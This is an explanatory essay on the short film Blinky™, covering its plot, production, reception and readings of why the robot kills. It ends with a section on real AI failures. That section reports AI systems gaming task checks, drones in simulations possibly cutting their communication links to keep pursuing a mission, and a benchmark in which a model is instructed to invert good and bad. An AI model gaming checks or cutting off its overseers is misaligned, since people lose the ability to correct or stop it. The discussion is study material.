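# Blinky™ (2011), Ruairi Robinson's short film about a household robot that obeys and kills

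## What happens in Blinky™?

*Blinky™* is a live-action science fiction horror short about a lonely boy and the household robot he gets for Christmas. The Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson wrote, directed and edited it, and released it free online on 20 March 2011. The boy tires of the robot and angrily shouts orders at it, including orders to kill. The robot later kills the boy and his parents in a way that matches things the boy and his mother said.

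Max Records, the lead in *Where the Wild Things Are* (2009), plays the boy. Video Detective, a trailer catalogue site, and other listings give the character's name as Alex Neville. The Escapist, an online magazine, calls him Andy in its review, apparently by mistake. Jenni Fontana and James Nardini play his parents, and Robinson voices the robot.

Listings give running times from 12 to 14 minutes. The online version lasts 12 minutes and 51 seconds, or about 13 minutes, according to *Blinky™* on Amara, a website where volunteers subtitle videos. The tagline on Robinson's own page, *BLINKY™*, is "Soon every home will have a robot helper. Don't worry. It's perfectly safe." Another version of the tagline, in Frightcore's listing, *Blinky™*, ends with "Your Kids Are Safe", which hints more strongly at the plot.

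### The house and the robot

Short of the Week, a site that recommends short films, describes the Nevilles' home as well-to-do but toxic. Mr. and Mrs. Neville are too busy with their constant quarrels to notice what the fighting does to their son. The arguments are ordinary for a failing marriage, and viewers who wrote content notes for parents on IMDb thought them not especially intense.

Outside the house, the world looks much like 2011. Robinson told the Young Director Award, a competition for new directors, that the look he wanted was "a future that's almost exactly like the present with subtle differences." Most of the differences are robots, and nobody in the film seems to find them remarkable. The television news reports on combat robots. Alex comes to want a more advanced household model than Blinky. In a park, Blinky stares at a female robot, loses concentration for a couple of seconds,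 and asks her whether she wants to "have fun".

Blinky is a small machine with a smile on its face. It does housework and plays with children, and it speaks in short, childlike lines, mostly offering or asking to play a game or be someone's friend. Sheerly Avni, in *Blinky™*, a notice for the website Open Culture, writes that it catches, cleans, plays hide and seek, and will wait for its owner in the rain. She thought it closer to WALL-E, the gentle rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 Pixar film, than to the murderous Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*. Thacker (2011), in *Eye candy*, called it an unnerving cross between R2-D2, the helpful little robot of *Star Wars*, and HAL, the soft-spoken computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reviewer in CinemaChords' *A Short Mission* was most struck by the robot's movement, which seemed fluid and lifelike enough to pass for real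 technology. A viewer who reviewed the film on IMDb sensed something eerie about Blinky from the beginning, well before it does anything wrong.

### From Christmas to the rain

Alex first sees Blinky in an infomercial that shows a smiling mother, father, boy and girl with their robot. The price is $999.99. The manufacturer advertises Blinky as a friend as much as a household helper, and Alex believes it. He asks his parents for a Blinky for Christmas because he hopes it will make his own family as happy as the one on the screen.

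The boy gets the robot, and at first he is overjoyed. A montage in the style of a home video, set to cheerful music, shows them playing together. For a short while, the Neville house looks something like the advertisement.

The parents, however, go on fighting. Blinky plays, helps and is always friendly, as advertised, but Alex wanted it because of his parents' marriage, and it has no effect on that. His disappointment turns into boredom and then dislike. He looks longingly at the newer robots and ignores Blinky when it keeps asking him to play. When his parents' arguments upset him, he takes it out on the robot. The content notes on IMDb warn of overtones of bullying throughout the film, which might upset some children.

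One rainy afternoon, Alex uses a game of hide and seek to get rid of Blinky for a while. Presumably with no intention of hiding, he makes Blinky the seeker, tells it to count down from one million, and leaves it outside. Blinky starts the count, which would take about eleven and a half days at one number a second.

### The orders

Later Alex loses his temper and gives Blinky a stream of conflicting orders. He tells it to be still and to clean up, which it cannot do without moving. He also tells it to kill his mother and father, the dog, Alex himself, and everyone else. Blinky malfunctions and crashes.

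Alex tells his mother, Mrs. Neville, that the robot is broken and that they need to buy a new one. She suggests rebooting it instead. She also tells him to clean up his mess, and warns him that if he does not, she will tell Blinky to "clean and cook him for dinner".

This last remark matters a good deal later. Mrs. Neville makes it to her son after the crash and before the reboot. It is the kind of threat a tired parent makes without meaning it, about an order she might give the robot if he leaves the mess where it is. The idea of cooking anybody comes from her, as Alex's own outburst was about killing.

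Alex reboots the robot. This seems to restore Blinky's factory settings, which should erase everything it has stored since it was sold. It asks Alex, "Will you be my best friend?" Alex goes back to ignoring it.

### The warnings

After the reboot, Blinky turns up in Alex's bedroom during the night, still counting down for the game of hide and seek from the number it had reached before the crash. The Escapist's reviewer took this to mean that Alex's commands to count down from one million and to kill people had both survived the restart.

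The next day the dog is gone. The film does not show what happened to it. Alex thinks the robot had something to do with it, and he tells his mother he is afraid. She does not believe him. He has already asked her once for a new robot, and she supposes he has grown tired of this one and is making up a reason to replace it.

A news report announces a recall of Blinky models, with what The Escapist calls "stunningly bad timing", but Alex pays no attention. On the magazine's forum, a reader commenting under Westbrook's *Robot Buddy Becomes Killer in Stunning Short Film* said the best thing in the film was a television announcement that plays behind Alex. It lists things that may cause a Blinky to malfunction, and Alex has spent the past few minutes doing more or less the same things.

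The next day Alex flies into another rage and throws an electronic tablet at the robot. The tablet breaks and scatters glass across the room, but Blinky is unharmed. When Alex sees the mess, he gets even angrier and blames Blinky for it. Blinky goes to the kitchen to "clean".

Blinky counts down from ten. It takes an electric carving knife out of a drawer and calls out the seeker's line from hide-and-seek, "Ready or not, here I come!"

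The Escapist's reviewer took this to be the end of the count Alex started in the rain, and guessed that days, weeks or even months had passed. The scenes after the reboot seem to cover only a few days, so either Blinky counts faster than a person or the film skips some time. The reviewer also thought the robot turned to its murderous instruction once the count was done. That fits what happens to Alex, but it fits the dog's disappearance less well if Blinky is to blame, because the dog disappears while the count is still running.

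### Dinner and the police

That evening, Mr. and Mrs. Neville are eating meatballs at the table. Blinky is with them and Alex's chair is empty. Mrs. Neville asks the robot whether it has seen Alex. Blinky replies that he is right there, at the table.

Blinky has killed Alex, cleaned him and cooked him, and his parents have been eating him. Alex had told the robot to kill him, and his mother had talked of having him cleaned and cooked for dinner, so Blinky has done what both of them said. The parents scream and choke, and Blinky asks whether it has "done good".

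The boy and his parents die off screen, and viewers have to work out the parents' deaths from the blood. Another IMDb reviewer complained that the film spends twelve minutes setting the stage and one minute on horror. On The Escapist's forum, one reader asked where the bodies were. Another replied that a lot of gore would have been expensive, and that Blinky running about with that grin and slicing people up could easily have been funny.

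A notice on television then tells the public to get in touch immediately if a Blinky behaves abnormally. The Nevilles are already dead, and Blinky is wiping up their blood when two police officers arrive at the house. It lets them in and shuts the door behind them.

Alex's list had ended with everyone else. The final shot, about two seconds long, shows Blinky cutting into its next victim, apparently from the victim's point of view, as blood sprays over the robot and the lens.

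## How was the film made, and how did it find its audience?

The robot in that last shot is computer-generated, and Robinson did most of the work on it himself. *Blinky™* cost very little and came out about a year and a half after the first test footage. By then it already had an online following, much of which came from Robinson's earlier shorts and from a very large film he ended up not making.

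### Robinson before *Blinky™*

Robinson, who is from Dublin, worked in post-production and visual effects before directing commercials, according to the biography in Alcine's *Blinky TM*, a programme page from the film festival of Alcalá de Henares in Spain. He made his name with *Fifty Percent Grey* (2001), a computer-animated short that earned an Academy Award nomination in 2002. Short of the Week noted that in 2002 it was still quite rare for one person with a PC to make a 3D film. In the synopsis on IFI Archive Player's *Irish Oscar Nominated Shorts*, from the Irish Film Institute, a bloodied soldier wakes from death in an empty landscape and finds only televisions and video players, which play him upbeat messages about eternity in heaven, purgatory and hell. The infomercial in *Blinky™* has some of the same misplaced cheerfulness.

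*The Silent City* (2006) was Robinson's first work with live actors. Cillian Murphy plays one of a group of soldiers wandering through a wasteland after some catastrophe. *VOTD*, a "video of the day" post on the film news site SlashFilm, praised everything except one showy shot that passes from a crane to a plane to a helicopter. The writer at Short of the Week didn't much like the film, but thought it showed off Robinson's directing and effects well and was the main reason people began to talk of him for a big effects film.

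The big film was *Akira*, a live-action remake of Katsuhiro Otomo's 1988 Japanese animated film. Warner Bros. hired Robinson in 2007, according to *Akira Live-Action Film Test Footage* (2015), an article on ComicBook.com. To help the studio secure the rights, he made a "rip reel", a set of clips from other people's films that suggests what a new one might be like, and added some test footage of his own. Anime News Network's *Hughes Leaves Live Action Akira Project* (2011) dates the public announcement to 2008 and says the film was to be Robinson's first feature as director. SlashFilm's *WB's Live-Action Akira Remake Is Dead?* describes a plan for two films, produced by Leonardo DiCaprio's company, with the action moved from Neo-Tokyo to "New Manhattan".

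In mid-2009 the horror news site Bloody Disgusting reported, in *'Akira' Project is Dead as a Doornail*, that Robinson had left and that the project was over. But Warner Bros. continued it with other writers and another director, Albert Hughes, who left in May 2011, two months after *Blinky™* came out. Robinson, meanwhile, had gone back to short films.

### From *Bad Robot* to *Blinky™*

In late 2009, a short animation test by Robinson began circulating on film blogs. In it, a small robot dances to a Shirley Temple tune for a few seconds against a very basic background. The test advertised a film titled *Bad Robot*. In the tagline, parents were told that their kids were "perfectly safe".

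The publicity presented *Bad Robot* as a science fiction comedy. *Bad Robot The Movie*, a post on io9, Gizmodo's science fiction site, also called it comedic, but the writer, who loved the dance, thought the robot's red, smiling eyes looked murderous. SlashFilm's writer suspected that the film might turn out to be more horror than comedy, and imagined a cross between *Hardware*, about a killer robot, and *Fido*, about a boy with a pet zombie, but added that this was "probably totally off". The guess was rather good, given that the only material available was a dance and a tagline.

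Neither site knew whether *Bad Robot* would be a short or a feature. Both joked about the name, which J.J. Abrams's production company already used. SlashFilm's writer wondered whether a cease-and-desist letter was on its way.

By November 2010, when a teaser trailer came out, Robinson had changed the title to *Blinky™*. The clash with Abrams's company may have been the reason. The trademark sign also suits a story about a product. The teaser introduced Max Records as the boy and had little comedy left in it. Gizmodo's *When adorable robot pals turn to murder* was enthusiastic about a cute object threatening a child whom nobody believes, and whose parents get angrier the more he protests.

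The teaser lasts less than 40 seconds. Within days of its release, Robinson had a job directing *The Animators*, a feature about astronauts on Mars who find bacterial life and then start to die, which came out in 2013 as *The Last Days on Mars*. JoBlo's *Blinky director Ruairi Robinson set to direct sci-fi horror feature The Animators* linked the job to the teaser and compared Robinson with other directors who had recently got studio work through short films and fake trailers, among them Fede Alvarez, who made *Panic Attack*. The teaser may well have helped, but the talks had probably begun earlier, since a few days is very little time to hire a feature director and Robinson had been a candidate for large effects films since at least 2007.

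### A robot with no effects budget

The Irish Film Board, the state agency that funds Irish cinema, paid for *Blinky™*. Robinson put the budget at €45,000, about $60,000 at the time, and all of it went on the shoot, leaving "a grand total of zero" for visual effects. The crew filmed in Granada Hills, a suburban part of Los Angeles, with a cinematographer credited as Macgregor.

Robinson based the script on his own short story. When the Young Director Award asked him where the idea came from, he said that he always regretted answering such questions. He then said that he liked robots and that the film came out of "things I hoped for, and things that let me down". He thought viewers could probably guess some of those things, and he had hidden others under "several layers of protective metaphor".

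Robinson had no money for effects, so he did most of them himself. He designed Blinky, built it as a 3D computer model, and animated it with motion capture, which records an actor's movements and applies them to a computer-generated figure. He then lit the model to match the filmed scenes and composited it, layering it into the footage so that it seems to stand in the room with the actors. The effects took nine months "of hell", as he put it in a remark quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat.

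The worst part was making Blinky look wet in the rain scene. There was no robot on the set to soak, so someone had to add the water afterwards. Drops have to land on the surface, run along its curves and fall off the edges, and all of this changes whenever the figure moves. Water also bends and reflects light, and everybody knows what a wet object looks like, so small mistakes are easy to see. "There's a reason why you don't see too many wet CG characters," Robinson said, and he meant even in films that cost $100 million. A dry scene would have been easier to make, but the rain does a good deal to make viewers sorry for Blinky, which makes the later scenes nastier.

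Sources differ on who wore the motion-capture suit. Robinson writes that he gave "the body mocap performance" and that all footage of him in the skintight suit "has been permanently destroyed". But the cast list in Video Detective's *BlinkyTM* credits Joe Childs with Blinky's performance capture and motion capture. Both men may have done some of it. For example, Childs might have played the robot opposite Max Records on set and Robinson might have recorded other movements later, but that is a guess.

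The music is by Ólafur Arnalds, an Icelandic composer who combines piano and strings with electronics. The credit reads "courtesy of Erased Tapes", his record label, so Robinson may have used existing recordings rather than commission a score, which would have been a sensible way to save money on this budget.

### Did it go viral?

Robinson released the film on Vimeo, a video site popular with filmmakers, on 20 March 2011. Short of the Week featured it the same day and said that people had been eagerly awaiting it since the animation tests of 2009. io9 ran a post titled *The full short for Blinky™ (the bloodthirsty pet robot) has been released!*, which recalled the Shirley Temple dance that had first hooked its writers. The Film Stage, which had posted the teaser the year before, found the film through the film blog Quiet Earth and posted it too. Effects artists also passed it around. The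 computer-graphics blog lesterbanks embedded it on 27 March, and Thacker recommended it on the trade site CG Channel two days later.

Within ten days, *Blinky™* had reached science fiction fans, film fans and computer graphics professionals. Most of them could have found it through a handful of specialist sites, several of which had been following the project for more than a year. This is a little different from the usual viral video, which quickly reaches an enormous public, mainly because viewers send it to each other. Some viewers did pass *Blinky™* along. A blogger at The Science Fiction Review, writing in *Blinky, your new best friend*, got the film from Geekologie, a popular blog about gadgets and oddities, and volunteers on Amara set up a page to subtitle it.

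View counts would help settle the matter, but none of the notices from March 2011 includes one. Even a reliable Vimeo total would be hard to interpret today, because it would combine many years of viewing without showing how fast the film spread at first, and it would leave out any copies that other people uploaded.

For a time, Robinson's original video of Blinky™ was hard to access. The blogger at The Science Fiction Review noticed that it seemed to have acquired a password, and linked to a copy with Spanish subtitles instead. According to a later note on the same post, the original had been down "for quite some time" but was back. The post gives no dates or reason. Filmmakers sometimes lock a film while they enter it for festivals or try to sell it, and Robinson may have done the same. The interruption would have kept some people from watching the film.

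Interest lasted beyond the first few weeks. VentureBeat's undated article compares the robots of the future with voice assistants "like Siri", so it probably appeared after Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. *Blinky™* also played at festivals. The programme page from Alcalá de Henares lists it as an Irish film of 2010, perhaps using the year of the shoot, and names Nick Ryan as its producer. The page describes *The Last Days on Mars* as Robinson's upcoming first feature, so the screening took place in 2013 at the latest.

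*Blinky™* received its most important recognition on 7 June 2012, when it won the Narrative category of the Vimeo awards at a ceremony in New York. The awards received 14,567 entries from 147 countries (Vimeo, 2012), but these were spread across 13 categories, so *Blinky™* competed against only a fraction of them. A panel of three judges chose the winner in each category, who received a $5,000 grant. The judges included the director Edgar Wright and the actor James Franco, though the announcement does not list which categories they judged. The grand prize, worth another $25,000, went to *Symmetry*, by the filmmaking collective Everynone.

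Because panels chose the winners, the prize is better evidence of what other professionals thought of the film than of how many people had watched it. Short of the Week's *Vimeo Festival Award Winners* offers a small clue about its audience. It said that anyone who followed online film closely would find no surprises among the winners, so by the summer of 2012, people who cared about short films on the internet generally knew *Blinky™*. On the surviving evidence, "viral" is probably too strong a word for its reach.

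### What critics thought of the craft

Most of the reviews were only a paragraph or two long, and the robot received the strongest praise. Short of the Week called the film "truly masterful", but only in its visual execution, and said it might write more later. Thacker, who writes for people who know how such effects work, thought Blinky outshone the human cast.

SlashFilm's reviewer, in *Watch The Short Film 'Blinky'*, also thought the technology worked quite well, and took the robot for a mixture of puppetry and computer graphics. Robinson has spoken only of a computer model. If there was no puppet, the robot looked solid enough for the reviewer to think it had been on the set.

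The story impressed people less. The Film Stage had "seen the basic plot before", a fair criticism, since stories about robots turning on their owners are about as old as stories about robots. It still recommended the film for its high production values and "crazy ending". SlashFilm's reviewer minded the familiarity less. According to that review, viewers realise about halfway through how things will go and why, and the dread that the teaser had led them to expect depends on that realisation.

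SlashFilm's one complaint was that the parents' few scenes should have been stronger, to give more power to the boy's situation and what finally happens to him. This seems right. Alex treats Blinky badly because he is unhappy at home, and if the film shows little of that home, he can look like a spoilt child who is bored with an expensive present. Some viewers did see him that way, including the blogger at The Science Fiction Review, who thought he was just "an annoying kid" and found the robot lovable. Nine months of work on Blinky gave the robot more presence than the parents, and it drew some of the sympathy that the script needed for the boy.

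### The Seedance clip

In February 2026 Robinson reached a much larger audience with a 15-second film of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a ruined rooftop. Neither actor had taken part. Robinson had used Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and wrote on X that the clip "was a 2 line prompt". The screenwriter Rhett Reese, in The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026), called the development "nothing short of terrifying". Robinson said in The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026) that he had made the clip "as a dumb joke". He also asked why a studio would spend seven months simulating water when a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes. He had spent nine months on the effects for *Blinky™*, including a wet robot. Aron Peterson, a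 software developer with experience in visual effects, doubted that two lines of text had produced the clip. He said he had found footage on Seedance's own website of two stuntmen performing the same fight in front of a green screen, Kotaku (2026) reported, and he suspected that the software had only replaced their faces and the background. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* sided with Peterson but could not find the footage on the site. Both accounts could be partly true. Seedance accepts images and video as well as text, according to RTÉ's *Has one Irishman's 15-second AI video killed off Hollywood?* (2026), so Robinson could have typed two lines and supplied a reference video. The software has since been used for much longer work. In July 2026 Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, released *Nightborne*, a science fiction short about as long as *Blinky™*. He based the faces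 and voices on real actors, but Seedance 2.0 generated every shot, according to Zhong's *Neill Blomkamp发布AI生成科幻短片Nightborne* (2026).

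## Does the robot obey, malfunction or take revenge?

Nobody in *Blinky™* explains why the robot kills. Most viewers think it is obeying the Nevilles' orders, malfunctioning, or taking revenge on Alex. Each explanation has to fit the same few orders and remarks. Viewers have to guess at some of what the speakers meant, but this is rarely difficult.

| The words | Who spoke | What the speaker probably meant | What Blinky does |
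|---|---|---|---|
| Count down from one million | Alex, to Blinky | Stay out of my way for a while | Starts counting, and continues after the reboot |
| Be still | Alex, to Blinky | Leave me alone | Crashes, then moves about freely after the reboot |
| Clean up | Alex, to Blinky | Make yourself useful | Crashes, and later goes off to "clean" and fetches a knife |
| Kill my parents, the dog, me and everyone else | Alex, to Blinky | I am furious | Crashes, and later kills Alex, his parents, at least one other person and perhaps the dog |
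| If the mess stays, she will have Blinky "clean and cook him for dinner" | Mrs. Neville, to Alex | Tidy up | Cleans and cooks Alex, and his parents eat him |

### Obedience

The Escapist's review opens with the complaint that robots "can sometimes take you a little too literally". On this reading, Blinky has no wishes of its own about the killing. It treats an order to kill much as it would an order to play catch, and the order stands because nobody withdraws it. The technology website Next Nature leaned toward the same reading in a post titled "Does what we want it to do", asking whether Blinky really runs out of control or whether Alex handled it naively.

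The robot's manner at the dinner table is good evidence for obedience. Mrs. Neville asks where her son is, and Blinky tells her the truth, though it would have a reason to lie if it knew it had done something terrible. It then asks whether it has "done good", and sounds like a child who wants praise for finishing the chores.

The timing also fits. Mrs. Neville's threat depended on a mess, and Alex makes a new one with the tablet shortly before he dies. If the robot had stored her threat as a rule, the new mess would trigger it. Although Alex named his parents first, they outlive him, perhaps because the rule requires someone to be there to eat the dinner.

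The game of hide and seek shows how easily an order can last longer than the mood that prompted it. Alex probably wanted an afternoon to himself, but counting down from one million at one number a second takes about 11.6 days. Most numbers of that size take several seconds to say aloud, and at four seconds each the count would last more than six weeks. The later scenes seem to cover roughly three days, so Blinky would have to count about four numbers a second to finish in that time. The count does eventually end, but a household robot could never finish carrying out "Kill everyone," so Blinky could go on following that order for as long as it works.

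Blinky does not keep all its orders, which is a problem for this reading. Alex told it to be still, but it walks around the house after the reboot. Perhaps the order to clean up replaced the order to be still, while nothing contradicted the order to kill. But the reboot should have cancelled every order at once, and a robot that simply did as its owners wished would have restarted with none.

Mrs. Neville's remark is even harder to explain as an order. The robot would need to have been listening while it was out of action, and to have missed that she was talking to somebody else about something she might do later.

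### Malfunction

These problems are much smaller if Blinky is faulty. It resumes the count where it left off, so the factory reset failed to erase everything. The recall suggests that other families have had trouble with their robots, and the causes listed on television fit the way Alex treats his. Alex's cruelty may therefore have triggered a fault without giving the robot a motive.

Because Blinky crashes, it does not kill anyone when Alex first tells it to. The Escapist attributes the crash to contradictory commands that the robot could not follow all at once. It is also possible that the manufacturer had given Blinky a rule against hurting people, and that the order to kill conflicted with it. In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that facing a robot with an impossible choice "will disorder half its relays" at the mildest and destroy its brain beyond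 repair at the worst. With the milder damage, Blinky might keep its orders but lose the rule that had stopped it from carrying them out. The film never confirms that there was such a rule, but it would be strange for a robot sold as "perfectly safe" not to have one.

A fault can explain why the orders persisted, but not why the killings match them so closely. Blinky chooses a suitable tool, cooks a meal that two adults eat without suspicion, answers a question correctly and wipes up the blood, whereas one would expect a broken machine to stop, repeat itself or bump into the furniture.

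### Revenge

Some viewers thought Blinky had had enough of being mistreated. One reviewer on IMDb saw "a touch of sadism" in Alex, who asks for a replacement as soon as Blinky seems broken, and concluded that "revenge is a dish best served cold". JoBlo observed that children often treat their toys badly, and that Blinky takes this "a little differently than Woody or Buzz Lightyear", the forgiving toys of *Toy Story*. In 2023, a Spanish-speaking viewer on Rotten Tomatoes wrote that Blinky is sweet until its young master's ill-treatment changes it, and wondered whether a robot might have limits to what it will tolerate. In a 2012 comparison with another short about a boy and his robot, Short of the Week described Blinky as "HAL 9000-esque" and as having hidden intentions.

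In her notice on Robinson's film, Avni placed it in the tradition of "violent robot revolt", with *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, but with the conflict confined to one suburban home. "Revolt" is a slightly odd word for it, since robots in revolt usually stop taking orders and the Nevilles die because their robot obeys too many.

There is still a case for revenge. Alex leaves Blinky in the rain, shouts at it and throws a tablet at it, and Blinky fetches the knife straight after the tablet. Blinky also seems to have interests that nobody gave it, such as its interest in the female robot in the park. Feeding people their own children is also a very old form of revenge. Atreus does it to his brother in Greek myth, and Titus Andronicus does it to Tamora in Shakespeare.

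Atreus and Titus, who also serve children to their parents, make sure the parent finds out why, but Blinky never complains about anything Alex did, before or after the meal. Alex's mother gave Blinky the idea of cooking him. A grudge against Alex also gives Blinky no reason to kill two police officers it has just met, but Alex's order to kill everyone else includes them.

Malicious compliance, or following an order to the letter so as to harm the person who gave it, would combine obedience with revenge. Some American firefighters who objected to a rule that they must wear breathing apparatus once carried it on their backs without using it, although they knew what the rule was for. If Blinky is doing the same, it understands that Alex and his mother were only angry, and deliberately takes their words literally. This would explain why it carries out the deadly orders but drops the order to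 be still, which would have kept everybody alive.

Malicious compliance and literal obedience can look exactly alike from outside. They differ in what Blinky understood, and there is very little evidence about that. When it asks the female robot whether she wants to "have fun", it may be making an innuendo, in which case it knows that words can mean more than their literal sense. It may also just want to play, as it usually does.

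A combination of malfunction and obedience leaves the least unexplained. On this reading, the crash damaged something, the reset didn't erase the orders, and Blinky carried them out as cheerfully as it does everything else. Revenge is still possible, but the robot never mentions a grudge.

### "Little Lost Robot"

Asimov had already imagined a robot that obeys and resents at the same time. His story "Little Lost Robot" first appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1947, according to TV Tropes' *Little Lost Robot*. Asimov's robots normally follow a First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. At the story's research base in space, robots kept dragging technicians out of radiation that was too weak to hurt them, so the government ordered a few robots built without the part about inaction.

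One of these, Nestor 10, keeps pestering a physicist called Gerald Black to repeat an old experiment. Black has broken a piece of equipment, lost five days of work and had no letters from home for a couple of weeks. He swears at the robot at length and tells it, "Go lose yourself." Nestor 10 hides among 62 robots that look just like it and denies being the one everybody is searching for.

Black says, "I meant it only figuratively," and Alex could say the same. An investigator points out that Black was the person most entitled to command the robot and gave the order with the greatest possible urgency, so nobody can now overrule it. The Nevilles are worse off in one respect, because they don't know there is an order to overrule. Black's superiors send for an expert, who makes him repeat his exact words and tone of voice, but when Alex says he is afraid of Blinky, his mother thinks he wants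 a new toy.

Calvin, the expert, doubts that obedience alone explains Nestor 10's behaviour. She thinks it could tell from Black's tone that he was insulting it, and that it now needs to prove itself superior to people. When she tricks it into revealing itself, it insists that it must not disobey, but also that it is "powerful and intelligent" and that its master is weak. It begins to force her to the ground, and Black stops it with a burst of gamma rays. Calvin says afterwards that the remains of the First Law were still holding it back.

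Calvin has good reason to suspect Nestor 10 of resentment because it lies and boasts, but Blinky does neither. Blinky shuts the door behind the police officers, which is sinister in the circumstances, but is also what people usually do after letting someone in.

### The missing safeguards

Blinky lacks four abilities that people tend to take for granted in each other. It cannot tell a figure of speech or an outburst from an instruction. It does not consider who should be able to give it which orders. It never treats an order as expired, and it does not refuse orders to hurt people.

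In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) distinguish the literal meaning of a request from what the speaker intends, and both from the decision to accept it. They say that before accepting, a robot should consider whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to, can do it now, is obliged to by its role, and would break any moral or social rule by doing it. Blinky would pass the practical tests, since it knows how to use a carving knife and has enough time to do so.

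The test about roles would block many of Alex's orders. Briggs and Scheutz reserve certain goals for an "administrator", who has more authority than an ordinary supervisor. A family robot could likewise let a child start a game of hide and seek but take orders involving knives only from adults. Under their broader rule on harm, the robot counts any action that might harm someone as unsafe and may refuse it, whoever gives the order. This rule clearly covers "Kill my mother".

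In their much gentler demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing near an edge to walk forward. It refused because there was nothing ahead to support it. When the person promised to catch it, it agreed and walked. It is sensible for a robot to reconsider, since circumstances change and it can be wrong. But the person could have been lying, and a household robot that an angry boy could talk out of a refusal would not be very safe.

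None of these tests deals directly with an outdated order. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, comes closer with the example of a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. In Mirsky's model, a robot keeps a permanent goal, such as the handler's safety, and works out the handler's current goal, which can change. It then infers how the handler plans to reach that current goal and checks the plan against both goals. If it finds a conflict, it can ask a question, suggest something else or override the command. If Blinky had checked again before opening the drawer, it would have found that Alex was no longer asking for anybody's death.

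Asking the boy at the time whether he really wanted his mother dead might have helped less, because a boy in a rage could easily shout "Yes!" So a robot should refuse to do harm whether or not the speaker means it.

Someone also has to decide when people may overrule a robot's refusal. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) would let users insist on a risk to themselves, but not on a danger to bystanders, who have not agreed to it. This rule protects Mr. and Mrs. Neville, but it would let Alex, who also told Blinky to kill him, insist on his own death. Elsewhere, Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an operator should have no choice where obeying would do direct, serious harm to the user or anyone else. That must be the better rule for a child ordering his own death.

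Of the four safeguards, only the refusal to do harm could have reliably saved everybody on its own. A check on authority might block Alex's orders but still let his mother's remark through, since she is an adult and presumably one of the robot's owners. An expiry date wouldn't stop an order that the robot carries out at once. Recognizing idioms would have been enough in this house if Blinky had guessed right every time.

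### The family

In another reading, the film is about the boy, and the robot's motives hardly matter. FilmAffinity, a film database, summarizes it as a story about what a boy's anger leads to as his parents' marriage falls apart. SlashFilm called Blinky "a good little fulcrum" for the problems in the boy's life. CinemaChords warned readers never to tell a servant robot to kill everyone, but found beneath the black comedy "a boy who just wanted things better".

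Robinson's own account gives this some support. He told the Young Director Award that the film was "inspired by some things I went through". Alex hopes a present will make his family happy and is disappointed, which may well be one of the things Robinson thought viewers could guess. He did not say so, though, and it would be rash to treat the film as a record of his childhood.

The family reading is compatible with any of the other three, and unlike them it explains why anyone in the house talks like this. Mrs. Neville threatens to have her son cooked, and Alex tells a robot to kill his parents, but neither means it. People in a home with so much shouting probably learn to ignore much of what they hear, but Blinky has not. Because it obeys, the family's ordinary cruelty has consequences they cannot undo.

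This reading explains the dinner very well, but it is less convincing for the police officers who come to the door, since they have nothing to do with the marriage.

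## Do real AI systems fail by taking orders too literally?

VentureBeat wrote that the film showed "a much more likely reality" of the dangers of AI than Hollywood's films about machines that overthrow their makers. It expected those dangers once intelligent robots became as common as smartphones. The article gives no argument for this, and a film can be more realistic than those Hollywood films without being very realistic.

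Real AI systems do cause trouble without hating anybody, but seldom by mistaking a figure of speech for an order. A current chatbot would almost certainly interpret a mother's threat to have her son cleaned and cooked as a demand that he tidy up, and it would normally refuse an order to kill the mother. More often, AI systems satisfy the checks on a task while defeating its purpose, even though many seem to recognize that purpose.

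### Obedience and rebellion

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, makes a fuller case that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion. It contrasts HAL, which kills because it follows the logic of its mission, with Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator* that attacks humanity to preserve itself. People are bad at specifying exactly what they want, and a system that efficiently pursues a badly specified goal can do great harm even if it is neither conscious nor malicious.

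The commentary gives examples from outside film. Trading algorithms built for speed and profit set off a sudden market crash. YouTube's recommendation system increased engagement by promoting controversy and misinformation. Military simulations suggest that drones may disable their communication links if the links interfere with the mission.

These are cases of obedience only in a loose sense. Alex tells Blinky to kill, but nobody told YouTube's software to spread misinformation. Engineers gave it a number to increase, and controversy happened to increase it. The drone is an even stranger example, because its operators would need the link to call it off, and a drone that cut the link would look to them very much like a rebel. The commentary traces HAL and Skynet to the same problem, a goal that doesn't match what people want, so the contrast is weaker than its title suggests.

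AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of AI, illustrates the problem with King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and literal-minded genies. It says some people now think this kind of failure is less likely because language models appear to understand what users intend, though others disagree. It also advises readers to use fiction as illustration, not evidence. That applies to *Blinky™*, since Robinson could make his robot do whatever the plot required.

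Neither Brookings nor AISafety.info uses *Blinky™* as an example. VentureBeat's remark is a journalist's opinion. There is no good reason to credit the film with influencing research or policy.

### Would a language model make better decisions?

Robots in fiction make terrible decisions, and *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compares them with a real model's. The researchers had a language model recall important decisions by robots and AIs in 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books, and write alternatives to each. People then judged a small sample, 264 possible answers to 51 questions, as desirable or undesirable. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same answers, and the researchers counted how often it agreed with the people.

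In some tests they also gave Gemini a "constitution", a list of rules to apply. In others they told it to swap its ideas of good and bad, to see whether the rules would hold. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all the human judges agreed.

| Whose decisions or judgements | Agreement with people | Agreement after the instruction to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| The fictional machines | 21.2% | Not applicable |
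| Gemini with no constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws after one automatic revision | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules generated from science fiction and then revised | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Random guessing would agree with people about half the time, so the fictional machines did much worse than chance. This is partly because stories need something to go wrong, as when HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors in *2001*.

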